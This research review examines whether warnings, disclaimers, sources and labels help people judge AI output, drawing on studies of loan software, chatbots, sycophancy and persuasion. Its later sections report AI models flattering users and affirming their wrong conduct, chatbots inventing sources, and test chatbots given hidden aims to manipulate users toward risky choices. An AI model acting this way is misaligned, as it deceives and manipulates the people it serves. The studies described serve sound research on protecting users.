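
| | Old software | New software |
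|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the software alone | 100 | 60 |
| Mistakes left after the officer rechecks self-employed applicants | 0 | 60 |

Although the software has improved, the bank's decisions have become worse because the officer is still using a mental model of the old version. Experience will eventually correct that model if the officer finds out that the new decisions were wrong. A sentence on the day of the update, such as "this version is more reliable for self-employed people but less reliable for people who have recently moved", could correct it immediately. To write that sentence, the bank would have to test each version before release, and it would also have to replace the old description everywhere it appears. The algorithms in Popowski and colleagues' experiment never changed, so the results don't show how quickly people give up a mental model that used to work.

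### Guessing what a language model can do

The loan software does one job, but people ask chatbots about almost anything, and no short text could list everything a chatbot gets wrong. Users have to generalise from the answers they have already seen. To study how people do this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked them how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

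With most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers searched for pairs that would make them change it. They also trained a program on the results to predict when people would revise their estimate. It predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Some of the inferences were reasonable but wrong. After seeing a model calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong. In another case, the model correctly tracked football players who were swapping positions, but failed on a very similarly worded question in which the players started in different positions. The model was Llama 2, from 2023, and current models would be unlikely to make these mistakes.

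Vafa and colleagues also make a more general argument, which does not depend on any particular model. They describe how well a system f performs in use as

Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if the system answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of people's questions to the system that are question x. A standard test fixes the questions in advance. In real use, people choose them according to what they think the system can do, so h depends on f.

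A more capable system can therefore produce worse results. In their example, one system can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Users of the first system learn to give it only arithmetic, while users of the second see it solve hard problems and give it all three kinds of question. With ten questions of each kind, the first system gets all ten of its questions right and the second gets 20 out of 30. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two systems are equally useful. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, people are better off with the weaker system.

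The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models, using their program's estimates of what people would expect. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 matched expectations worst, scoring 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. That difference is tiny, and all eight models are now out of date, so the ranking is of historical interest. A description could still help with the underlying problem by telling users of the second system in the example that it can't do single-variable calculus.

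Users may not work this out on their own. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) is an earlier study of what people expect from themselves, other people and AI agents. Its participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, and still did after seeing evidence that they were not. They also overestimated the AI relative to themselves. He and colleagues suspected that participants in their loan experiment did the opposite, so whether people overestimate or underestimate the AI may depend on the task.

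Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react when an AI fails at something easy. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid the highest price they would pay for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

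The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been due to chance. They suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if it is easy to see. People accept, for example, that a calculator can do arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In this experiment, the failures were either all on easy diagrams or all on hard ones, so both patterns were about equally easy to notice.

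The bids also suggest that people responded weakly to what they saw. If the tool succeeded as often on new diagrams as on the first ten, a chance to use it would be worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. Bids fell by only six cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. People had to write their own requests, so they may have allowed for the risk that a bad request would make the tool fail. The average bid also doesn't show whether people learned which diagrams the tool would fail on, which they would need to know to use it well.

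Developers may find it hard to tell people briefly what a general-purpose language model does well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a description by subject, such as "good at medicine, weaker at law", would often mislead. Language models' success varied greatly between prediction tasks that used the same dataset, and expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were not a reliable guide either. The study recommends checking a model on each task separately, which is practical for a company with one product but impossible for a notice about everything a chatbot might do. In many tasks, however, the models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities. A label on each answer may therefore be more informative than a description of the whole system, provided that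 people understand it.

### What use does not show

A user's first few cases can be very misleading, even if long use might teach them a system's weaknesses without any description. If a system is right 80% of the time, about one user in five will see it get 14 or fewer of the first 20 cases right, and another one in five will see it get 18 or more right. From those cases, the first group would think the system is at most 70% accurate, and the second would think it is at least 90% accurate. Yin and colleagues worry about the first group, who may give up on a good system too early.

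It is unclear how long a bad impression lasts. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what participants did after ignoring an AI that contradicted something they were almost certain of. On the next task, they adjusted their beliefs after seeing the AI's recommendation in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. But when the researchers accounted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the original gap may have arisen because some people seldom change their minds about anything.

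Rare errors are a bigger obstacle. If a system is right 99% of the time, 82% of users will see no mistakes in their first 20 cases. Weaknesses that affect one group take even longer to notice. Suppose the loan software is wrong about 20% of self-employed applicants and 10% of everyone else, and one applicant in ten is self-employed. After 100 applications, a loan officer has seen ten self-employed people. More than a third of officers will have seen at most one mistake among those ten, which is no higher than the rate for everyone else. The bank, with records of 100,000 applications, could easily find the difference and describe it in one sentence.

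Even this assumes that the officer recognises every mistake. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues point out that people can notice a wrong output only if they have another source of information. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants, using each applicant's CV and an AI system's score. For three of the applicants, the score was 40% too low. Participants' ratings differed more from the wrong scores than from the accurate ones, so with a CV to check against, they could tell to some extent that something was wrong. Half of them also saw explanations of the scores, and their ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores, so the explanations seem to have made those scores more convincing. A loan officer can check an applicant's file but usually can't learn whether someone the bank refused would have repaid the loan, so the officer may never recognise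 wrongful refusals as mistakes.

Most of Popowski and colleagues' participants did not find the rule, even after seeing a whole feed and practising with feedback. The applicant has much less to go on, because she sees only one decision and is not told whether it was right. Her refusal letter would look the same whether the software wrongly refused 1% of self-employed applicants or 50%.

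## Whether warnings about mistakes help people catch wrong answers

A company can print a general warning, such as "this chatbot can make mistakes", without knowing where its system fails. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether warnings and other cues protect people from false answers. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they cite, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

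According to the review, nearly all of these experiments measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. Many also do not show whether a warning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or only made them accept fewer answers overall.

### What one sentence can tell a reader

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a general warning appears on all of them. Now suppose the system instead adds "I'm not sure" to 25 answers, 15 of which are wrong.

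| | Right answers with the warning | Wrong answers with the warning | Chance that an answer with the warning is wrong | Chance that an answer without it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can make mistakes" on every answer | 80 | 20 | 20% | No such answers |
| "I'm not sure" on some answers | 10 | 15 | 60% | 7% |

Someone who rejected every answer marked "I'm not sure" would catch 15 of the 20 errors but also reject 10 correct answers, for a d' of about 1.8. The general warning can't be used this way because it doesn't single out particular answers. It can still correct the belief that the system never errs, and it may prompt people to check answers they would otherwise have accepted, but they would have to find the errors through their own checking.

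The general warning also doesn't indicate how many mistakes to expect. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses 5% of the time and the second 60%, and otherwise they respond "I don't know." If every guess is wrong, the first model gives 62 answers, 2 of them wrong, and the second gives 84, 24 of them wrong. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is true of both, but a reader should check the second far more often.

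### Disclaimers inside the reply

Many chatbots permanently display a warning at the edge of the screen, where regular users may stop noticing it. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested a disclaimer that appeared inside each reply. In a Canadian university course on databases, 199 students completed an assignment with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

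The researchers also tested descriptions of the tutor. Before using it, some students saw the full instructions the researchers had given the model, and others saw a short summary of its goals and restrictions. A third group read an unrelated text. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds.

Students answered the first question alone, then could consult the tutor and revise their answer. The question was hard and the tutor handled it badly, partly because it tended to agree with whatever option a student proposed. On average, students lost 0.10 marks out of 1 by consulting it, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

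The descriptions did not prevent this loss. They made students expect more help from the tutor, and these students lowered their ratings of its helpfulness more than the others did after using it. But students who had seen the full instructions gained less confidence in their answers than those who had read the unrelated text, which may be a benefit because the tutor's advice was so poor.

The disclaimer did somewhat better. Students who saw it lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Those who saw it also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, which might mean they were thinking harder about the problem. But the tutor was mostly unhelpful on this question, so any student who ignored it would have done better. The result therefore can't show whether the disclaimer helped students recognise bad advice or just put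 them off advice in general.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment that can separate the two. In it, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. After each answer, they read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong.

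One group saw the model's advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with highlighting on the words the model had been less certain of choosing. A fourth saw an argument or calculation that stopped short of the answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending. The table gives the results for the logic questions, excluding cases where people already agreed with the advice. The last column is calculated from the other two.

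| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Discrimination (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The disclaimer was the only version that reduced reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on right advice, and the only one that significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance (p = .04). This is the best evidence in favour of general disclaimers on chatbots. The result is surprising because the same sentence accompanied right and wrong advice. Perhaps the disclaimer made people read the argument more carefully, but they spent hardly any more time on it. They also couldn't do what the disclaimer asked, because the researchers had told them not to consult other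 sources.

The result also rests on only two logic questions and about 170 decisions in each group. The researchers compared three versions on several measures and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so one result at p = .04 could easily be due to chance.

In the jar task, the disclaimer seems mainly to have made people more cautious. If following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer reduced the share of people who followed helpful advice from 80% to 74%, and unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%. Their ability to tell helpful from unhelpful advice stayed the same, at a d' of about 0.57. With stricter or looser definitions, this ability was slightly better with the disclaimer, but the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance did not improve significantly under any definition.

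### Short lessons about AI

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment with Estonian students in their last year of school. One group spent about four minutes reading a lesson on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. A comparison group read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to accept each solution.

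| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The lesson made students significantly more likely to reject right solutions, but its effect on how often they rejected wrong ones was small enough to be due to chance. Students who had the lesson got about 4.6 of eight decisions right, compared with 5.0 for the others. With only 36 students, the experiment can't establish that the lesson damaged their judgement, but it gives no sign of improvement.

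A possible reason is that most students who rejected a wrong solution apparently could not solve the puzzle themselves. They had four remaining options, one of which was right, and they chose it in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The lesson taught them that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but they would have had to follow the mathematics to find one in a mathematical argument.

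Students who took the lesson also didn't feel better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the comparison group, although they did feel better informed about how it works and how to use it. The researchers excluded five other students, about a fifth of those assigned the lesson, because they spent less than 30 seconds on it. If a school handed out the same text, the results of students who barely looked at it would count too.

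Other short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that the system performed worse on unfamiliar data. This text was closer to a behaviour description than a general lesson because it named a kind of case to watch for. Puppart and Aru also cite a trial in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both kinds of mistake. Both studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

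Encouraging distrust more directly seems to work no better. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice became worse over time. Telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance, and tended to make it worse.

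Lessons can make people more selective about what they ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a brief animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both lowered people's intention to use it for riskier questions, from 3.1 on a five-point scale to 2.4 with the animation and 2.7 with the images. Neither affected their intention to use it for less risky ones. This selectivity is more useful than general caution. But people can judge a question's risk without recognising a wrong answer, and the trial measured only what they intended to do.

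In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer lesson, a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged about 13 to 15 predicted whether a question would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it and revised it. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a question to ask for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete reply.

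Pupils who had attended used 52% of the poor suggestions, compared with 67% in the other group. They used good suggestions almost as often as the other group (74% compared with 79%). After using a poor suggestion, they asked a follow-up question in 59% of their attempts, compared with 28% in the other group. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

The workshop may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, the pupils had practised a specific skill, checking whether the question contained the information the chatbot needed. Puppart and Aru's students had only read advice, and their puzzles required mathematical skills that the advice could not teach.

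### Warnings when people can see the answer

If this explanation is correct, a general warning should work best when people can easily judge the answer for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, created nearly ideal conditions for such a warning. Participants classified pictures of imaginary tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common, and could see an AI's recommendation as they decided. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples. All ten of its mistakes were on samples with the same mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light.

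In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, only some participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also included a group who read the warning but classified the samples without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the ten samples on which the AI was wrong.

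| Experiment and message | Without the message | With the message | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| 1: "80% correct" | 29% | 20% | Not tested |
| 2: general warning | about 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 3: general warning | 35% | 32% | 4% |

On samples where the AI was right, people with and without a message did about equally well. In the first two experiments, the messages therefore seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. People resisted wrong advice more often without rejecting more of the right advice, because they could see for themselves which was which.

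Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that companies should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group given no information only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning and found almost no benefit while people were using the AI. Averaged over both experiments, people misclassified about 24% of these samples with the warning and about 32% without it, so a general warning may prevent about a quarter of such mistakes under very favourable conditions. People who had no AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples. The AI's advice therefore caused most of the errors in the other groups, and the warning did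 not prevent most of them.

The experiments also measured whether people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had read no warning misclassified 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for those who had read one and 6% for those who had never used the AI. The researchers think the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the evidence is inconclusive.

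At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 17%. The average estimate was 22% among people who had read nothing about its accuracy, 27% among those who had read "20% wrong", and 35% among those who had read "80% correct". The first group's estimate was the most accurate, yet that group had followed the most wrong advice.

### Doubt about a particular answer

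A chatbot can also express doubt about individual answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them could see an invented AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems..." Participants could also use any other source.

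People who saw first-person expressions of doubt agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw no expressions of doubt. Impersonal expressions had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

The researchers had attached the phrases to right and wrong answers alike, so the wording gave no clue to which were wrong. Someone who accepted every confident answer and reversed every doubtful one would have got four out of eight right on average, the same as someone who accepted them all. People must have gained their advantage some other way, most likely by thinking again or looking the answer up. According to later work by some of the same researchers, they seldom clicked the links in the AI's replies, but they were free to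 search elsewhere.

This makes the experiment a better test of whether warnings prompt people to check answers than of whether expressed doubt helps them tell which answers are wrong. A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should help more. Kim and colleagues note that the confidence and doubt language models express have been poorly matched to their accuracy. If a model writes "I'm not sure" before right answers and states wrong ones firmly, a reader who relies on this wording will do worse.

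In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found a consistent gap between how reliable models' answers were and how reliable people thought they were, according to a summary by Blanchard and colleagues. When the researchers matched the confidence expressed in the model's explanations to its internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike a general warning, the adjusted wording varied with the chance of an error.

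The highlighting in the experiment on logic questions also varied from word to word, but it barely helped participants tell right advice from wrong. It marked words to which the model had given a low probability, which can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the conclusion. Participants were told only that red words were uncertain. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and rejected more of it whether it was right or wrong. A signal on each answer is therefore not enough if it doesn't follow the errors closely or readers can't interpret it.

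### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources let readers check whether an answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. The researchers then gave 308 people prepared answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

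Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did, so testing only right answers would have made explanations look better.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this cue would not have helped readers with the other nine. The experiment doesn't show how people react when a right answer has a muddled explanation.

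Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That is a risk if the sources are poor, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which chatbots invented sources or linked to pages that did not support their answers.

A trial with older adults in China shows that source labels can affect what people say they will do even when the labels don't refer to any real source. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 people aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel or services and another about sleep. Half of them also saw a note that the answer might be incomplete, advice to check it, and labels such as "authoritative source A".

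On a seven-point scale, people's intention to check the answer averaged 4.7 with these additions and 4.4 without them. Their willingness to follow the advice did not change significantly. When people could open a panel of source information, 42% of those with the additions did so, compared with 27% of those without, but after adjustment for other differences between the groups, the difference could have been due to chance.

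Yu and colleagues also report an improvement in what they call trust calibration. Their index subtracts people's intention to check the advice from their intention to rely on it. This measures something closer to caution, because it doesn't compare trust with the accuracy of the answers, which the researchers did not vary. The trial suggests that older adults notice such additions and find them easy enough to read, but it can't show whether they would catch a wrong answer, because they weren't tested on one.

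Blanchard and colleagues prefer cues that direct people to riskier content and make checking easier. Cabrera and colleagues' behaviour descriptions clearly helped only with the woodpeckers, although Blanchard and colleagues count them as a success across three tasks. The evidence for providing sources is stronger. The loan officer's software could link each figure in its assessment to the document it came from. These links would help the officer find a debt that the applicant had already repaid, but not a flaw in how the software weighs correct figures.

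### Fewer medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing these alternatives, the share of AI outputs with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025).

If the disclaimers used to appear mostly on doubtful answers, readers lost a useful signal, but if they appeared more or less at random, readers lost only an occasional reminder to check. The experiments on logic questions and tissue samples suggest that such reminders help only a little, and unreliably, though even a small benefit could matter when millions of people ask about their health.

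Companies have little commercial reason to bring disclaimers back. A warning fits poorly with advertising that presents a chatbot as reliable, and Blanchard and colleagues suggest that such marketing can suppress the doubt a disclaimer is meant to raise. Disclaimers also seem to offer limited legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

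## Whether warnings about flattery and persuasion reduce their effect

A warning that a chatbot flatters its users is easier to apply than a warning that it makes mistakes, because people can usually see when it is agreeing with them but often can't tell which of its answers are wrong. However, people can know that a compliment is insincere and still feel better about themselves. Even if they believe the warning, it may lower their opinion of the chatbot without changing what the chatbot leads them to think.

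### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several behaviors that researchers have measured as sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, endorsing people's conduct in personal conflicts, supporting their existing political views, and failing to question how they describe a situation.

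OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, but other models flatter users too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that on average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

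The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version treated their conduct as justified, and the other disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. The confidence intervals imply that these differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. People also trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again.

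Comparing a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one may overstate the effect of flattery, because disapproval could account for part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A warning on the flattering chatbot can't give people the challenge they would have got from the disapproving one.

There is still good reason to warn people, because many do not notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 12 of 24 people who used both a more and a less sycophantic chatbot noticed no difference. Many of the others attributed the difference to how they had written their questions.

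Telling people only that they are dealing with an AI does not seem to reduce the effect of flattery. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the same reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgement about as much either way. This is unsurprising, since the word "AI" gives readers no reason to expect flattery.

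### Banners about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels that do give a reason. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot for eight exchanges. One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- a basic banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human";
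- a sycophancy banner, which said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- an impact banner, which added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner, which resembles the labels in recent legislative proposals, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows how the other two groups differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

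| What people rated | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it was | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How likely they were to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How right they had been in the conflict | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

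The first four differences were statistically significant for both banners, and the last two were not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give people a false sense of protection.

The results support a weaker conclusion. The effects on feeling right are in the direction the researchers hoped for and almost as large as some of the effects on trust and objectivity. A difference in statistical significance does not show that the effects themselves differ. Showing that would require a direct comparison, which the researchers do not report.

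They had also decided in advance to count a result as evidence that a label did not help only if the confidence interval excluded any improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Of the four results for the two explicit banners in the last two rows, only the impact banner's effect on willingness to repair the relationship meets this standard. The other three do not rule out a small benefit.

The experiment also provides little evidence about what would happen if people's opinion of a chatbot changed substantially, because the banners barely changed it. With a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, a randomly chosen participant shown no banner would rate the chatbot as more objective than a randomly chosen participant shown one about 53 times in 100. The paper does not report how many participants noticed the banner.

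Still, the experiment makes a large benefit from the banners unlikely. Cheng and colleagues found that people felt more right after flattery than after disapproval, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The largest benefit within the confidence intervals, 0.20, is a third of that gap. But if disapproval caused half of the gap, flattery caused only about 0.3, and the banners could have removed more than half of its effect.

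Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a warning might fail. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the banners did not significantly reduce that feeling. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that they are swayed themselves. A warning may even lead people to rely on the system more, because they think they understand it. The experiment did not test these explanations, although the finding on feeling understood is consistent with the first.

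### Warnings that AI can persuade

A warning about persuasion had a clearer effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, talked to a chatbot that tried to change it, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle of the scale.

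Before the conversation, some participants read a 57-word warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy. The warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined four opinions with a choice of which charity should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = .053). Another group also read which side the chatbot would argue for. This reduced the change by 3.5 points compared with no warning (p = .046), only 0.3 points more than the general warning alone.

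Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 59%. In absolute terms, the reduction was about 2 points out of 100.

The 48% figure is harder to interpret than the 2-point figure. People without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and 2 points is only about a quarter of that. The two point figures come from separate calculations that weight the topics and experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the method. The 48% may also be too low, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the change was probably of this kind, which a warning could not have prevented.

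The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. The banners had the reverse effect, reducing trust in the chatbot but not detectably reducing its influence. The two experiments measured trust in different things, the first in AI in general and the second in the chatbot people had just used. But together they suggest that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether a warning protects people.

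Orchinik and Rand did not vary the quality of the chatbot's arguments, so the experiments can't show whether the warning made people more discerning or only harder to persuade. They suggest testing this in future work.

### Alerts during the conversation

Other researchers have warned people about manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, it labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could click a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of how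 it might affect them, and the aim it served.

Without these alerts, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points when they saw the alerts, a reduction of 78%. Fewer than one in 20 messages from people who saw the alerts challenged the chatbot's motives, so they did not need to confront it to get this benefit.

This is by far the largest effect of any warning in this section, but no company could offer the same alerts today. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

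Pressure to give the expected answer may also have inflated the effect. People with DISARM saw a full summary of the chatbot's manipulation when the conversation ended, and then rated their belief again. Someone who has just read a list of manipulative tactics may not want to admit that the tactics worked on them.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a working classifier and measured what people chose. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for instance by favouring a brand. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any warning and 53.7% with alerts at the moment of manipulation. Neither alerts that required a written response nor a briefing before the conversation helped significantly.

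With about 30 people in each group, the experiment is too small to establish that alerts work better than briefings. Influence again fell without any sign of greater awareness. People who saw the helpful alerts were no more likely to report manipulation than people who saw no alerts, and 80% of all participants never reported manipulation. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants reported only 4% of flattering replies as manipulative, and they followed the chatbot's recommendations more often after flattery (77%) than after any other tactic.

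### Why the results differ

The results for banners and political warnings are closer than they sound when described as "a 48% reduction" and "no reliable effect". The table shows the main experiments on the same scale. The figure for Orchinik and Rand is an estimate from their confidence intervals and is only roughly comparable because they measured changes in opinion.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Warning | Reduction in influence, in standard deviations |
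|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreed that the person was in the right | 16 or 30 words above the chat | 0.08 to 0.09 on feeling right, possibly due to chance |
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued against the person's political opinion | 57 words before the chat, or more than 90 for people who also read which side the chatbot would take | About 0.15 |
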